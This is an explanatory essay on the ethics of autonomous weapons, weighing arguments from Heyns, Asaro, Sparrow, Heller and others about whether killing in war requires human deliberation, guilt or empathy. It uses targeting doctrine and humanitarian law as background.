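# Human deliberation, guilt and empathy in decisions to kill in war

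## How a decision to kill is made, and what an autonomous weapon changes

People who use lethal force in war can weigh the reasons for and against an attack, feel for the person they are about to kill, and feel guilty afterward. An autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action once activated, does none of these things when it attacks. Philosophers, lawyers, officers and diplomats disagree about how much that matters. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that it matters a great deal. Governments have not settled the question. According to the Turkish news channel Anews, talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended with two more years of expert work and no decision on binding rules.

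People disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. A soldier aiming her rifle at a man decides differently from headquarters staff working through a list of depots and bridges.

### From detection to assessment

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, describes how a headquarters makes the decision in six phases. The commander states the objectives, which kinds of target matter most, how to identify them and who may approve them. Analysts then study enemy systems, such as air defences or fuel supply, and pick out the parts whose loss would hurt the enemy. Planners compare suitable weapons, the commander assigns forces, the units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. The phases overlap, and work often returns to an earlier one. Military lawyers advise throughout, and the staff keep a list of things nobody may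 strike.

The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence, which the Joint Chiefs call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a surveillance drone spots a pickup truck under some trees, a short walk from a farmhouse. This is the find step, and the staff still know little about the truck. They may keep looking, pass it to the slower planning process, drop it, or treat it as a possible target for today. To fix the truck, they point more sensors at it until they know exactly where it is, what it is (a rocket launcher with a crew of two) and roughly how long it will stay. Then they track it, and if they lose sight of it, they have to fix it again.

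Most of the deciding happens in the manual's "target" step. Operations staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may fire. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone nearby. Someone with the authority approves the attack. The order goes to a crew, who must keep checking what they are looking at during the engagement in case something changes. Afterwards the staff check what the weapon hit and consider whether to strike again.

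The time this takes varies widely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish "deliberate" targeting, for targets known in advance, from "dynamic" targeting, normally for those that come up in the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply to both, though staff with little time may know less about the target when they attack. "Deliberate" here refers to the timetable. Deliberation in the ordinary sense, weighing reasons for and against an attack before deciding, can take seconds or days, and a target that was on a list for a week may have received less of it than one that a duty officer argued over for ten minutes.

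Dozens of people may spend several days planning a strike on an ammunition depot. They can consult a lawyer, choose a smaller bomb, or move the attack to the night, when the workers have gone home. But the work is divided, and the pilot who releases the bomb may know little beyond the coordinates and the time. By contrast, a soldier on patrol who turns a corner, meets a man holding something long and dark, and shoots him does all the finding, identifying, deciding and firing herself, in a second or two. That is all the time she has to consider whether the object is a rifle, whether his hands are coming up and who is behind him, though training and the rules of engagement have settled much of this beforehand. Yet she sees his face, which the people planning the depot strike probably never do. Time to think and contact with the person about to die do not always occur together, so an argument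 for the value of one does not automatically support the other.

Armies also deliberately make some decisions early. For targets that may vanish within minutes, the Joint Chiefs advise coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance. They also note that a commander may accept more risk to civilians in order to act quickly when the target is a weapon of mass destruction. So even without autonomous weapons, much of the human judgement already happens well before the shot.

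### One truck, three ways of deciding

In the first case, the army attacks the rocket launcher under the trees with a remotely piloted drone. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. The crew may be a continent away, but they watch this particular truck, a superior approves an attack on it, and a crew member fires. If a child walks out of the farmhouse, they can wait. The missile may steer itself over the last stretch, but it steers towards a target that a person chose.

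In the second case the army uses a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who must still approve the attack. The software sifts a day of drone video and intercepted signals and lists forty vehicles on a screen in order of priority, with our truck fourth. An officer opens the entry, looks at the evidence and approves or rejects it. In their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) stress that the officer still decides whether to attack each particular target. If the software has mistaken a farmer's seed drill for a launcher, nobody dies unless a person believes the error and acts on it. But the software does affect which vehicles the officer looks at.

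In the third case, an officer decides in the morning that the unit will attack rocket launchers of a certain type, in a certain valley, between two and four in the afternoon. He has good reason to think few civilians will be there. He launches a weapon that carries sensors and a stored description of the launcher. At ten past three the sensor data from a truck match the description, and the weapon strikes it. The officer decided to attack launchers of this type, but nobody decided to attack this particular one, and he may not learn until afterwards which truck was hit, or when and where. Blanchard and Bruun describe such weapons as applying a general decision that people made in advance to a particular target. If the weapon misidentifies a target, it will attack unless something interrupts it.

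Under the definitions in use, the officer did not select the target by choosing its type. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has taken a similar position. In its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), members provisionally agreed to characterise such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A later United Nations transcript of the group's discussions includes the explanation that a weapon still fits this description when people set the class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to engage.

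Real weapons don't always fit neatly into one of the three cases. The American Patriot air-defence system, which Blanchard and Bruun use as their example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Switching modes can therefore change the launcher's category. Some autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises them and can stop an attack but need not start one, and the Pentagon still counts these as autonomous. Academic writers often speak instead of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. A piloted drone is also hard to classify if it loses its radio link just short of the target and finishes the attack on software,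 a problem that *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses as "last mile targeting". The case is much like a homing missile if the pilot had already picked out the truck, but like the officer in the valley if the software must look for one.

A weapon can count as autonomous without using artificial intelligence. Some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. The Pentagon's directive, however, excludes mines.

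### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies in all three cases. Many of its detailed rules on attacks come from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rocket launcher and its crew are military targets, but the farmhouse is one only if fighters are using it.

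Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test concerns what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so the outcome alone doesn't determine whether a strike was lawful. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

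Attackers must also take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances allow. They must call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the decision to attack, and a drone crew still watching the target can meet it more easily than an officer who has launched an autonomous weapon and stopped watching.

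Hors de combat, French for "out of the fight", describes a fighter who has been captured, is surrendering, or is disabled by wounds. Nobody may attack such a person so long as he makes no hostile move and does not try to escape. The protection can begin in an instant, when the driver of the truck puts his hands up. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, fears that autonomous weapons will fail to tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Her reason, given in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, is that the weapons do not understand contextual signals as a person does.

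### What the words mean

On the usual reading, the law permits a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep, running away or eating breakfast, but does not require her to. Mercy means sparing someone whom one is permitted to harm, so an army could obey the law perfectly without ever showing mercy. A soldier who holds her fire because an enemy has surrendered is obeying the law, but if she holds it only because he is nineteen and plainly terrified, she is showing mercy.

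Empathy and compassion may lead to mercy, though they differ from it and from each other. Empathy means understanding or sharing another person's feelings or point of view. A sniper who works out where a frightened man will run is using a kind of empathy to kill him. Compassion adds a concern that moves a person to prevent or relieve someone else's suffering. Neither guarantees good conduct, since a soldier may feel for her wounded friend but not for the stranger who shot him.

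In this debate, "guilt" usually means a feeling, and it can affect a soldier before or after acting. Anticipated guilt is the expectation that one would feel guilty for an act, and it can stop a soldier from killing. Retrospective guilt is the painful sense, after acting, of having done wrong. It comes too late to save the person killed, but it may change what the soldier does next time.

Feeling guilty is different from moral fault, which is having done wrong, and from legal liability, which is having to answer for it in court or pay compensation. A pilot bombs a house after careful checks have shown only fighters inside, then learns that a family was sheltering in the cellar. She may feel guilty for the rest of her life without being at fault or liable. A guard who shoots a prisoner and feels no guilt is both at fault and liable. A soldier who kills a sleeping enemy he could easily have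 captured may have committed no crime, but many people would still think he did wrong. It follows that a machine's inability to feel guilt does not by itself show that nobody is to blame for what it does, since the officer in the valley, for example, may still have been reckless.

### Where the parties divide

Some people think that killing without the capacity for deliberation, guilt and empathy is wrong in itself. They would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never hit a civilian, because they believe the people it targets are owed a decision by someone who can understand what killing them means. Casualty figures can't settle whether this view is right.

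Whether deliberation, guilt and empathy reduce wrongful killing is an empirical question. Empathy and the anticipation of guilt may stop a soldier from shooting, but she also brings fear, anger and exhaustion to the decision whether to shoot a man holding a long dark object. A fair comparison is between a particular weapon and the actual behavior of the people who would otherwise do its job, and the result could differ between a missile battery at sea and a crowded street.

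The parties also disagree about whether people can exercise these capacities before they launch a weapon. Planners of ordinary strikes already do much of their thinking in advance, which supports the view that they can. The officer in the valley may have thought carefully that morning, and even pictured the crews. But he was thinking about launchers in general, and could not have known that one driver would have his hands up at ten past three.

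## The argument that taking a life requires a person to deliberate

### Heyns's argument

Christof Heyns argued that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation" when he presented his report on autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter". According to the UN News article *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he also wanted governments to reflect, and to stop making and using such weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them.

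Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, granted that a robot might sometimes do better than a soldier, and he did not rest his case on the mistakes machines might make. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once, out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns then asked whether letting machines determine whom to kill would still be wrong if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives overall. If it would, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He applied this to attacks on enemy fighters as well as on civilians.

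His reason was that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Handing the decision to a machine rules out deliberation where it could have taken place. In a later book chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) wrote that a drone crew is physically absent from the battlefield, but with autonomous weapons people become psychologically absent as well, because computers determine when to use force and against whom. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the chapter's most demanding requirement, that a person "decide afresh" in each instance whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate.

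Heyns never set this out as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows.

1. Killing a person is so grave that, wherever circumstances allow, someone must weigh the reasons for and against it each time.
2. Only someone who understands what a death means, and who can answer for causing it, can do this weighing.
3. A machine can neither understand what a death means nor answer for causing it.
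4. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no person has weighed the reasons for and against that particular attack.
5. So an autonomous weapon kills without the weighing that killing requires.
6. Greater accuracy does not make up for the missing weighing.
7. Therefore nobody should use autonomous weapons against people, even if the weapons would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The phrase "wherever circumstances allow" reflects Heyns's own wording. Without it, he would have to condemn the soldier who turns a corner, meets an armed man and has no time to think. The phrase doesn't excuse the officer who sent a weapon into the valley to look for rocket launchers, because he could have used a piloted drone and kept a crew watching.

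The fourth premise is less secure, partly because of what Heyns wrote a year after the chapter. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, accepted weapons that remain under "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon. He accepted that people could have such control without being directly involved at the moment of firing. He thought that a commander who sends a weapon only where there are no civilians has made the decisions about civilian harm himself. Someone who loads one man's face into a weapon with facial recognition has chosen the target, though this claim weakens as more time passes between launch and attack. Heyns wanted to forbid only what he called full autonomy. His position is sensible but hard to reconcile with a demand that a person decide afresh each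 time. The officer in the valley might have enough control by the 2017 standard and still not meet the one Heyns set in 2016.

### Authority that cannot pass to a machine

Heyns uses comparisons to support the premise that a person must do the weighing. We let machines call the lines at a tennis match but not decide the verdict in a trial, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. These examples describe current customs, which can change, so the premise still needs a reason.

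Peter Asaro, a philosopher on whom Heyns draws, argues that nobody can pass the authority to kill to a machine. An army passes this authority down its ranks. Whoever passes it on has a duty to oversee the person receiving it, and that person can answer for how they use it. A machine can't answer for anything. Asaro also thinks the law of war requires an attacker to consider the lives at stake, which a machine doesn't do even if it sorts people perfectly into combatants and civilians. Heyns reports the conclusion that a non-human decision to kill is inherently arbitrary and that every resulting death violates the right to life. Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's position "Prohibitionism" and says it has intuitive premises and clear consequences for policy.

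Asaro relies on a comparison with courts. Even if a program could identify the guilty more reliably than any jury, many people would refuse to let it convict, because a defendant is entitled to put his case to someone who can understand it and ask whether the rule fits. But an enemy soldier gets no hearing even when a human kills him. He doesn't know that anyone is considering his case, and nobody speaks for him. The only part of due process left is one side's private consideration of whether to shoot. Perhaps that is worth insisting on because it is all he gets, but it is much less than a trial, so we can't assume that our feelings about trials apply to it with the same strength.

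The delegation argument is also an objection to some human decisions. Asaro requires that the person deciding have enough time, training and information to judge. Someone who approves a list of targets without these has the authority to kill but isn't exercising the judgement that authority requires.

### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that killing must be done for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons. They think that even if a weapon attacked and spared exactly the people a conscientious soldier would, its attacks would be morally deficient in one respect, because nothing in the machine responds to the facts that justify the killing.

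Suppose two soldiers shoot the same enemy machine-gunner, lawfully and with the same result. One does it to protect the village behind him. The other does it because he enjoys killing and has been waiting for a permitted target. Most people think something is wrong in the second case and would rather not send that man to war. An autonomous weapon that shot the gunner would have neither motive.

In the second case, we may be objecting only to the soldier's character. The village is equally safe and the gunner is dead in both cases, so one could hold that the killing was right but the man who did it was vicious. If so, the argument doesn't apply to a machine, which has no character to criticise. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need motive to affect whether the killing itself is right. The just war tradition offers some precedent, since it has long required a right intention of those who go to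 war, but requiring one behind each shot goes further.

In a passage that Heller quotes, they allow that if autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this might very well override the absence of right reasons. They therefore agree with Heyns about what a machine's attack lacks, but not with his sixth premise, that accuracy can never make up for it.

### What the target is owed

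The arguments from authority and from reasons concern whoever does the killing, but Heyns also argued from the position of the person killed. He wrote in the 2016 chapter that letting a machine determine whether to use force against someone may amount to treating that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". His 2013 report mentions the comparison with exterminating vermin.

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, want campaigners for a ban to put this argument ahead of concerns about civilians. Better sensors may one day keep weapons from mistaking civilians for fighters, but a machine would still be doing the killing. They are also troubled that an argument based only on protecting civilians suggests that using these weapons on soldiers is acceptable.

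Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, has tried to explain what the disrespect consists of. He starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which held that when we intentionally do something to another person, even in war, we must aim it at him as a subject, in a way he could recognise as directed at him. A soldier who shoots an enemy rifleman because he is firing at her meets this standard, since she is responding to something he is doing. An autonomous weapon at first seems unable to meet it, because there is no person relating to the target.

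Sparrow himself raises the objection that the weapon may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people he means to kill. The officer doesn't know who those people are, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away, and few people conclude that she has failed to treat her enemies as human beings.

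So Sparrow argues instead that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings. A corpse can't feel mutilation, yet soldiers everywhere know that mutilating it degrades the dead, and doing so is a war crime. The duty to respect a body holds across societies, even though they differ on what degrades it. Sparrow takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as evidence that people already understand death by machine as degrading, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is therefore wrong in itself.

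Sparrow's argument makes the wrongness of using these weapons depend on how people feel about them. If the public grew used to them, as it has largely grown used to missiles, his reason for a ban would weaken. People may also recoil because they expect the machines to go out of control, and that reaction doesn't express a view about respect. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, replying to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016), call the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They add that where it would be permissible to send soldiers, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

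The target's preferences do little to settle the question either. Heller points out that someone under bombardment can't tell whether a person or a program aimed the shell. Someone who faces his killer may find it worse to see a person who could spare him but doesn't than to face a machine.

### What the time itself contributes

Heyns's phrase "a moment of deliberation" can sound like a plea for slowness. Two invented decisions help to separate the time from the thinking.

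A sentry at a checkpoint sees a car approaching. In the two seconds before she fires, she notices that the driver has passed both warning signs, is accelerating and is alone, and that people are queuing behind her. Another officer has a request for an air strike open on his screen for two hours. He reads only the first line, answers some e-mail, eats lunch and approves the strike before his shift ends.

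Asaro should prefer the sentry's decision on three counts, and the officer's two hours don't improve his on any of them. The sentry considered the life at stake and can answer for it, while the officer only had the authority to do so. She also fired for the right reason, but he approved the strike to clear his screen. She showed more respect because she was responding to a particular man and what he was doing, and the officer gave no thought to anyone who would die.

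Training had prepared the sentry to notice those facts and react to them, but if she would have held her fire on seeing a child in the passenger seat, then the reasons were guiding what she did. Heyns's first premise requires that part of deliberation, though it may seem generous to call two seconds of rapid perception deliberation. How much weighing fits into two seconds is a question for psychologists.

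Suppose a manufacturer fits an autonomous weapon with a timer, so that it always waits two hours between detecting a target and firing. If delay had moral value of its own, the timer would partly meet Heyns's objection, and it clearly doesn't. The wait might still do some good, because civilians could leave, the fighters could surrender, or headquarters could call the weapon back. But these benefits come from what can happen during the wait, and they could follow whether a machine or a human being was waiting.

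Some people will feel that slowness also expresses respect. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison after ten seconds seems to insult him, even if the sentence is right, because her speed suggests she hasn't thought about him. But the insult would mostly disappear if he learned that she had stayed up all night reading his file.

Time matters because people need it to weigh reasons, and how much they need depends on the case. The sentry needed little because everything relevant was in front of her, but nobody can work out in two seconds whether the men who visit a certain house every evening are fighters or relatives. Whether extra time improves such decisions is an empirical question.

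A longer interval after the decision, by contrast, makes things worse. The officer in the valley had finished deliberating hours before the truck arrived. Heyns notes that the law's duty of precaution seems to assume people on the spot who can change the plan at the last minute, and he asks whether a weapon activated earlier leaves enough room for this. Heyns should object that the officer stopped deliberating too early, an objection that would hold even if the officer had deliberated for a week.

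### Whether a weapon decides anything

Heller thinks Heyns, Asaro and many others are mistaken to speak of machines deciding to kill, and finds it ironic that critics of autonomous weapons end up treating the weapons like people. A weapon carries out rules. For example, a rule might tell it to aim and fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. The weapon's behaviour may be hard to predict, but on Heller's account this shows only that the rules are general. Whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack has decided to kill, so the fourth premise is false.

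Schwarz and Renic agree with Heller in their 2025 reply that machines don't decide as people do, but deny that critics need to claim otherwise. They object to a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement. They also doubt that programming a weapon whose particular attacks nobody can foresee is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

Heller is right about the language, and his point seriously weakens the argument from right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that an autonomous weapon is inert, and describe its purpose as making decisions about who should live or die. But if it is only a tool, then, as with a rifle, the reasons that matter are those of the person who uses it, and she may have excellent ones.

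But he has not identified anyone who made the missing decision. Suppose a commander is allowed to shoot one of two captured spies and tosses a coin to choose between them. He has decided to kill a spy, but a coin can't decide anything, so nobody has decided which spy should die. The officer in the valley is in a similar position, though he chose more carefully than by tossing a coin. If the weapon decides nothing, then nobody decided to attack this particular driver, which is what Heyns complained of. So the dispute is about whether a decision about a class of targets is enough. Heller thinks it is, because commanders have always made decisions of that kind.

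### People whom nobody considered

Heller uses three cases to argue that if killing without considering the individual is wrong, then much of modern warfare is wrong, and autonomous weapons are no different in this respect. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below. Gunners who locate an enemy battery by radar and fire back will kill whoever is standing near the guns. Even some drone strikes, which sound more personal, have targeted groups of men because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without anyone knowing their names. Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey (2018) lists among the critics of the dignity argument, makes a similar observation about conventional attacks.

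Schwarz and Renic answer that knowing who the target is differs from understanding what it means to kill someone. Unlike a weapon, soldiers who fire into an area without seeing anyone still understand that they may be killing people, and they can take responsibility for it.

An autonomous weapon doesn't understand death, but neither does an artillery shell. The gunner who fires the shell should be compared with the officer who launches the weapon, and he understands what killing means as well as she does. Any difference between them must lie in what each decides. The gunner decides to fire at a particular place now, while the officer leaves the exact place and time open. Heller reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has emphasised this difference, arguing that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't apply his intent to each specific attack. Heller replies that armies have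 long used homing torpedoes and some kinds of area fire in much the same way.

Defenders of Heyns can respond in two ways. They can accept the comparison and condemn anonymous killing more widely. Heyns had some sympathy with this view, since he thought one reason for banning landmines was that machines lacking morality and mortality should not have power over life and death. Applied consistently, however, it would forbid most bombing and artillery fire, which few of the people calling for a ban on autonomous weapons have proposed. Defenders can instead require only that a person decide on each attack, at a known place and time, without necessarily considering each individual. This requirement separates the gunner from the officer in the valley, but it no longer ensures that somebody had thought about the dead man, as the appeal to dignity implied.

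### Lives that a ban could cost

Heyns asked what to do if autonomous weapons became clearly better than people at choosing targets and could save many lives, a question he foresaw would "haunt the debate". He answered that the rights to life and dignity would still forbid full autonomy. Heller sees this as the basic problem with all such arguments, because they would rule out a weapon even if keeping it off the battlefield meant more dead civilians. He doesn't claim to refute them, since one either accepts the premises or doesn't, but he expects most people to reject them once they see this consequence.

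Suppose that an army is going to attack fighters in a town. A human crew would kill ten civilians by mistake and an autonomous weapon would kill one, and the fighters would die in either case. If the army uses the human crew, a person decides whether to kill each fighter, but nine more civilians die. It is hard to explain to those nine why the fighters' claim to a human decision should come first. Heyns also cannot appeal to the idea that killing is worse than letting die, because the same army does the killing in both cases.

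Asaro argues that if a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than a crew can, the army should use it to advise the crew, and a person can still make the decision. Where this works, nobody has to choose between accuracy and human judgement. It won't always work, because the enemy may jam the link, there may be no time to consult anyone, or the crew may overrule correct advice.

In the remaining cases the two do conflict, and there the sixth premise looks too strong. Even Sparrow accepts that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons, based on their consequences, if they killed fewer civilians than human troops do. The lack of a human decision is more plausibly a serious wrong that saving enough lives could outweigh. Heyns would then have a reason to oppose autonomous weapons that are only as accurate as soldiers, or slightly more accurate, but at some point a larger difference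 would outweigh it. That difference is still a forecast, and Schwarz and Renic call the belief that such weapons will morally outperform people in battle "an article of faith".

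## The argument that killing should weigh on someone's conscience

### The Hiroshima airman

Some critics of autonomous weapons care more about whether a death troubles anyone's conscience than about how long the killer thinks beforehand. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) begin their case against these weapons with Claude Eatherly, an American airman who felt immense guilt over his fairly small part in the bombing of Hiroshima.

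Eatherly flew a reconnaissance plane ahead of the bomber. According to Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, he ordered the message telling the bomber's crew that the weather made Hiroshima a satisfactory target. In 1959, while Eatherly was a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas, the Vienna philosopher Günther Anders read about him in a magazine and wrote to him. They published the letters that followed in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962).

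Anders wrote that people can now serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and which they would reject if they could. He called such people "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly had done a routine job at twenty-six and only later tried to repent of it. Anders admired the attempt but thought it had to fail, because nobody can feel repentance on the scale of 200,000 deaths, his figure for the bomb's victims. He contrasted Eatherly with the bomber's radar operator, who had called it just a bigger bomb, and with President Truman, who had said in an interview that he felt no pangs of conscience. Eatherly answered that people should re-examine their willingness to hand responsibility for their actions to a party, a church or a state.

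Much of Eatherly's story is disputed. Robert Jungk's foreword to the letters describes nightmares, suicide attempts, banknotes posted to Hiroshima, and hold-ups in which Eatherly took nothing because he wanted a court to punish him. The journalist William Bradford Huie later investigated his life, and Time's *Books* review of Huie's account reported that Eatherly enjoyed the attention and embellished the legend, for instance by claiming he took part in the Nagasaki raid. About ninety people took part in the two atomic bombings, according to Suri (2025) in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on*, and one man's disputed biography tells us little about how the others felt.

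Renic and Schwarz use Eatherly to illustrate their fear that systems leave people little room for moral judgment. They argue that an operator supervising an autonomous weapon has a narrow task, a poor view of the whole and perhaps a few seconds to object, so moral questions rarely come up. Eatherly is an awkward example because, if his guilt was real, working within a military system did not destroy his conscience, though his guilt came too late to help anyone in Hiroshima.

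### What guilt might accomplish

People who argue that killing should weigh on someone's conscience may be making a claim about restraint, about how we should respond to the dead, or about how societies behave. Each claim requires a different amount of thought before someone shoots.

Anticipated guilt can restrain a soldier before anyone dies. A soldier aiming at a man who holds something long and dark may wait another second because, if the thing is a broom, she will have to live with having shot him. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that most people have an innate resistance to killing because they understand what a death means, and that a machine could not share this resistance. Anticipated guilt requires at least a moment of deliberation, since the soldier has to picture the outcome before she acts, but that moment can come long before the shot. The officer in the valley could have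 pictured a dead farmer while choosing his two hours, and then chosen a different two hours.

A soldier can feel guilty about a killing without having deliberated before it. A sentry who fires after two seconds may still lie awake over it years later. People value this guilt partly because feeling it means recognizing that the dead person mattered, and partly because it can lead the soldier to make amends and to learn. He may want to do something for the family, or may be slower to fire the next time.

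Repair and learning can happen without guilt. An army can investigate a bad strike, pay the family and rewrite its procedures even if no one involved feels guilty. If the mistake lay in a weapon's software, engineers may be able to correct every copy, whereas one soldier's guilt mostly helps only that soldier learn. Guilt can also hinder repair and learning, because people who feel ashamed of an error have a reason to hide it. Acknowledgement is harder to replace, because a compensation office can pay a widow without anyone in it being sorry.

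Rosert and Sauer make the claim about society in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They write that democracies have already shielded themselves from many of the political consequences and financial costs of their wars. If machines do the killing and no soldier bears the psychological burden, they argue, a society passes on the moral burden as well and risks losing touch with democratic and humanitarian norms. This readily leads to the fear that such a society will kill too easily. The argument also depends on deliberation, but by voters and ministers rather than by the soldier. She need not have thought at all before killing, as long as her distress afterwards makes them think before they send anyone else.

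Soldiers' distress can restrain leaders only if it reaches them, and the American drone programme suggests that it may not. Renic and Schwarz quote Barack Obama's remark in 2020 that the machinery of the programme had started to become too easy, and that he had to remind everyone involved that it wasn't target practice. They also cite many accounts of heavy psychological strain among the crews. So the crews suffered for what they did, but their superiors still found it easy to order strikes. Soldiers' guilt may restrain a government very little unless the public hears of it and cares.

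Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that a democracy will go to war more readily if it can fight without losing soldiers. He adds that going to war becomes easier still if the weapons also kill fewer civilians. But he thinks this objection applies to modern warfare generally, since most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Soldiers' deaths probably influence voters more than guilt about killing does, so Rosert and Sauer's point about moral burden may add only a little to the familiar one about casualties.

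### Regret without fault

Many killings in war are not wrong, at least by the usual standards. Two ideas from moral philosophy suggest that even a soldier who kills lawfully and for a good cause has something to feel bad about.

Bernard Williams introduced the idea of agent-regret in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", using the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about it regrets that it happened, but the driver feels agent-regret, which is regret that he did it. He may want to do something for the parents, although he knows that nothing will make up for their loss. His friends rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, yet we would think less of him if he agreed at once and carried on with his day. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Sussman, who holds that other people should let the driver off the hook,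 but that the driver should resist letting himself off.

The pilot who checked carefully but missed the family in the cellar is in much the same position. She did nothing wrong, so guilt in the strict sense would be a mistake, but she could feel agent-regret without making that mistake because it doesn't involve believing she was at fault.

Unlike the lorry driver, soldiers usually choose to harm someone. In his 1973 essay on dirty hands, which deals with deliberate choices, Michael Walzer imagines a politician deciding whether to have a captured rebel leader tortured, because the man probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may have done what he ought to do and still be guilty, and that we should want a politician who knows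 this about himself.

An ordinary case makes this seem less contradictory. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, and gives it to the one who is more likely to live. She chose correctly. But if the other patient's daughter asks her about it, she owes the daughter more than an account of the survival rates, because her reason for saving the father still mattered, even though she had a stronger reason to save the other patient. Similarly, a commander may lawfully order a strike that he expects to kill three civilians, if the military advantage is great enough. The reasons for sparing those civilians still matter even if he has stronger reasons for the strike, and a commander who felt nothing about their deaths would seem not to have noticed what he was giving up.

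A utilitarian can reply that guilt over a correct decision is an error, but a useful one, because a politician who feels sick about ordering torture will be slower to order it again. On this view, guilt has value only if it restrains people or leads them to repair the harm.

Even if Williams and Walzer are right, they haven't shown that killing is impermissible when nobody is troubled by it. A lorry driver who feels nothing after accidentally killing a child has something wrong with him, but his lack of feeling doesn't make the accident worse for the child. Their two ideas show that a decent person would be troubled by a justified killing. Anyone who uses this as an objection to autonomous weapons must also show that the weapons leave nobody in a position to be troubled.

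### Soldiers who have no time to feel anything

In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) responds to the argument that only someone with emotions can kill another person respectfully. He doubts that human soldiers meet this standard. He says that having emotions can't be enough, because a soldier would also have to use them at the right moment, and the battlefield is arguably the worst place to expect that. A soldier who fears for his life may see the enemy as little more than an obstacle to his survival. Lim suggests that if killing without the proper feeling is wrong, a ban on autonomous weapons could turn out to ban human soldiers too.

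Heller agrees that very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life. Lim offers his view of the battlefield as an opinion, without a study of what soldiers think as they fire. But it is plausible, and it weakens the claim about restraint, because people can't be held back by the prospect of guilt if they have no time to imagine it. A soldier may still hesitate out of habit if her upbringing and training have made her slow to aim at a child. Many attacks also follow hours of planning, when people can anticipate guilt.

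Renic and Schwarz reply to this kind of objection by accepting that soldiers and the organisations around them constantly fall short of the standard, but arguing that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to meet it. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the capacity does nothing for a person whose killer could have considered him and didn't. It helps people only if some soldiers use it some of the time, so we need to know how often they use it and how many people they spare.

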